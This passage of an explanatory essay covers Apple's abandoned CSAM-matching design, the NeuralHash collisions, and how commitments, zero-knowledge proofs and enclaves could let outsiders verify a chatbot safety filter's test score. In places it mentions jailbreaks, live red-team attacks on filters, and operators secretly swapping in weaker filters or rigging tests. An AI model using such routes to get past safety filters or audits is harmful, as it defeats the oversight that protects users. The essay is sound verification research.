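A government might press Apple to send one person a different list, such as one containing political images. To prevent this, Apple would build the list into the phone's operating system, distribute the same signed system worldwide, and never update the list separately. It would also publish a root hash of the encrypted list for each version of the system. A root hash is a cryptographic fingerprint that, unlike a perceptual one, changes completely if the list changes at all. Users could compare the root hash in their phone's Settings menu with the one on Apple's website. Security researchers could inspect the code that calculated the phone's hash.

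If the numbers matched, users would know that they had the same list as everyone else, but not that it contained only abuse images. Apple could not check that itself, because American law did not allow it to hold the originals. It therefore planned to use only fingerprints supplied independently by at least two organisations under different governments. An auditor could visit Apple's campus and confirm that it had combined the lists correctly, without seeing the images or the raw fingerprints. Apple relied on its human reviewers to notice if two organisations made the same mistake or colluded. Apple gave no date for publishing the root hash, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021).

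### The extracted model and the end of the plan

That August a developer calling himself Asuhariet Yvgar found a version of NeuralHash in iPhone software already in use and rebuilt it. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported that another user then produced two different images with the same fingerprint. Roboflow soon found two such pairs among ordinary images. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the one it would use. If so, outsiders had tested a different system from the one Apple intended to deploy, a gap that also weakened Anthropic's 2025 report.

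None of this contradicted Pinkas. When he called the chance of a false match negligible, he meant the chance that the encryption would match a fingerprint that was not on the list. His proofs did not cover two images sharing a fingerprint. Bruce Schneier complained in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) that Apple had considered the cryptography but not how attackers would treat the system as a whole. That seems a little harsh, since Apple anticipated deliberate false matches in its threat model and added the second fingerprint to catch them. An attacker would have had to defeat that second fingerprint without a copy to practise on, and then deceive a human reviewer.

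The more damaging objection came from civil-society groups, which feared that the system would rapidly expand to other kinds of content, especially under pressure from foreign governments (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023). Apple promised to refuse government requests to expand it, but no fingerprint could verify that Apple would keep that promise. Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and later abandoned the plan. In 2023, it explained the decision much as its critics had argued, saying that scanning for one kind of content could open the way to wider surveillance.

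Later research shows how much more the public could have checked. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed protocols that would let a service:

- prove that outside groups had approved the secret list;
- prove that a particular lawful image was not on it;
- eventually tell users about false matches involving their photos.

The second protocol would reassure someone worried about a famous protest photograph, but it covers only the images people think to ask about. The third would let users discover errors that the company might prefer not to disclose. Scheffler and colleagues concede that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust the list or the software that uses it.

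### Three tools for a chatbot filter

iPhone owners would at least have had a copy of Apple's list on their phones. A chatbot's filter runs on the company's servers, so the company has to give outsiders something else to check.

The simplest option is a commitment, a published fingerprint that ties the company to a file it keeps secret. The company collects everything that determines the filter's decisions, including the weights, the threshold, any written policy and the code that connects them. It adds a salt, which is a long random string, and publishes

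*h* = H(salt, file)

where H is a cryptographic hash function. Later it can show the file and the salt to an auditor, who recalculates *h*. If the company has changed a single weight, the result will be different, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) uses the same method to stop a seller from swapping a dataset after advertising it. The salt prevents guessing. If a company committed to its threshold alone, without a salt, an attacker could calculate the fingerprints of 0.00, 0.01 and so on up to 1.00, and see which one matched.

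A commitment shows that the filter hasn't changed, but not that it works. To show that the filter earned a particular score, the company can use a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) did this for several kinds of model in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a compact type of zero-knowledge proof. Their method has four steps.

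1. Software translates the model into a long list of equations, each covering a small part of the calculation.
2. It creates a large proving key for the company and a small verification key for everyone else.
3. The company runs each test question through the model and produces a proof that weights with the published fingerprint satisfy all the equations and lead to that answer.
4. A further proof combines the answers and releases only the total score.

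The company could skip the last step and publish the separate proofs, which would take less computation. But those proofs include the model's individual answers, so if a filter were tested on public questions, attackers could see which dangerous questions it had missed.

Attested hardware replaces most of the mathematics with a processor that has a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, whose memory the computer's owner can't read or alter. When the enclave starts, the processor takes a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a key that never leaves the processor. Anyone who trusts the processor's maker can check the signature to know which software is running. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used an enclave to test a language model while hiding the model from the auditor and the test questions from the model's developer.

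### From a fingerprint to a verified score

Suppose an operator wants to prove how well its biology filter works, and an auditor has written 1,000 dangerous questions and 4,000 harmless ones. The following procedure adapts the one that Schnabl and colleagues designed.

1. The operator publishes a salted fingerprint of the filter before it knows anything about the test.
2. The auditor publishes a fingerprint of the questions and the marking software.
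3. An enclave starts with software that anyone can read. The chip signs that software's fingerprint, along with a new encryption key made inside the enclave.
4. The operator and the auditor check the signature, then each encrypts its files with a key that only the enclave can recover.
5. The enclave decrypts the files, recalculates both fingerprints, and stops if either differs from the published one.
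6. It runs the test. The filter catches 940 dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 20 harmless ones.
7. The chip signs a statement containing the two fingerprints and the totals, and the enclave deletes everything else.
8. The statement goes into a public log, where anyone can check the signature.

The public can now be confident that a filter with this fingerprint had a 94 per cent detection rate and a 0.5 per cent false positive rate on this test.

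| Information | What the public learns | What the auditor learns | What the operator learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The filter's weights, threshold and policy | Their fingerprint | Their fingerprint | Nothing new |
| The test questions | Their fingerprint | Nothing new | Their fingerprint |
| The totals | All of them | All of them | All of them |
| Which questions the filter got wrong | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

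The arrangement in the last row keeps the filter's weaknesses from leaking, but it also prevents the operator from fixing them and the auditor from checking doubtful marks. The operator and auditor could agree to let a few people see the errors, though the operator would then know some of the questions.

A zero-knowledge proof would not suit this test as well, because the operator has to produce the proof itself and would normally see the questions. It is better for public tests, and it does not require anyone to trust a chip maker. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips so that a forger would have to defeat all of them, but a thief could then steal the filter or the questions by breaking into any one of them.

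### What the prototypes cost

| Model tested | Parameters | Method | Time | Other cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | Zero-knowledge proof | 3.1 seconds per image | 390 MB proving key |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | Zero-knowledge proof | 35 seconds per token | 4.1 GB proving key |
| nanoGPT, a miniature language model | 250,000 | Zero-knowledge proof | 46 minutes per token | 219 GB proving key |
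| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Attested hardware | 0.54 seconds per token | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. The first three rows come from South and colleagues, and the last comes from Schnabl's group. Checking a proof is quick even when generating it is slow. The nanoGPT proof, for example, took 2.7 seconds to verify.

South and colleagues found that proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations. nanoGPT needed about 51 million operations per proof, and a small separate filter of the kind Anthropic considered in 2026 needs about 8 billion per token. At the same rate, a proof for one token would take about five days and require a proving key of 34 terabytes. These estimates use 2024 figures for a general-purpose tool, so newer or more specialised software may need far less time.

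Anthropic's linear probe is a more promising candidate because it would need less than half as many operations per token as the LSTM, so a proof might take well under a minute. But a proof about the probe alone would not show that the numbers it scored came from Claude. Showing that too would require a proof of the whole model's calculation.

Attested hardware can already run a model the size of an ordinary filter. The 8-billion-parameter Llama is as large as Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall in Young's comparison of open filters. If the questions in the example averaged 100 tokens, testing such a filter in an enclave would take one machine about three days and cost about $29, which is 48 times the 60 cents it would cost on an ordinary graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead as 21.7 times, but their own table shows that this figure comes from a run without an enclave. They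 expect the overhead to fall to about five times on graphics processors that support enclaves.

The prototype also had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it. The compressed model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test was 51.4 per cent, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full model. Their protocol can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. A company that audited a compressed filter and deployed the full one would have a verified score only for the compressed filter.

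### Unrealistic tests, special customers and frequent updates

A proof can confirm a filter's score on a test without showing that the test was a good one. Qwen3Guard-8B did far better on the public prompts in Young's study than on the new ones, and its developer could have proved the higher score without making customers any safer. A fixed list of questions also can't adapt as an attacker does. An enclave could instead let red-teamers attack a filter live and sign a count of their attempts, but someone would still have to judge which answers were dangerous. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that outside testers need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, and that enclaves, contracts and on-site work could protect the company's secrets while they do so.

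The company might also use a different filter from the one it tested. Apple would have given every phone the same software, but a chatbot company can easily give different customers different filters, and sometimes has good reason to. Schnabl's protocol deals with this by running the live model in an enclave too and attaching a signed statement to every answer, which would be expensive for a popular product.

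South and colleagues propose occasional challenges instead. The user gets an answer immediately, and the company must later prove, if asked, that the committed model produced it. If the company secretly uses a weaker filter for 1 per cent of messages, an auditor who challenges 300 messages at random has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of them, by the rule of three. Random challenges will almost certainly miss an exception made for one customer in a million.

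*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another approach, a device that takes fingerprints of the data passing through an AI company's computers so that an inspector can later rerun part of the work and compare the results. Taking fingerprints more often would leave the inspector less to rerun but give the company more fingerprints to store. Even a complete match would show only what the computers had calculated. It would not reveal a fault in how the product used the results, such as the one that let Anthropic's testers keep reading an answer after the filter had flagged it.

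Frequent updates make this harder, because every retrained filter has a new fingerprint and no verified score. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it could retrain a filter in under an hour. If customers had to wait three days for an audit, a known jailbreak would keep working in the meantime. A company could release urgent repairs at once and have them audited afterwards, with a public log showing how long each unaudited version had been in use. Attackers could also use the log to see when the filter had changed, which might prompt some to look for new gaps.

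An auditor can check whether an update helped by running the same fingerprinted set of secret test questions on both versions. But each run reveals a little about the questions. An operator could submit a fake filter that blocked only messages mentioning viruses, and the totals would reveal how many of the questions mentioned them. The auditor would need to limit the number of runs and eventually replace the questions, after which new scores would not be comparable with old ones.

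The operator can also object that it can't contest questions it has never seen. An auditor might include harmless questions labelled as dangerous, or set a test so easy that any filter would pass. A panel of biologists could read the questions in confidence and sign the questions' fingerprint, much as outside groups would approve the secret list in Scheffler and colleagues' protocol. The public would have to trust the panel's judgement of the questions but could check the rest of the audit.
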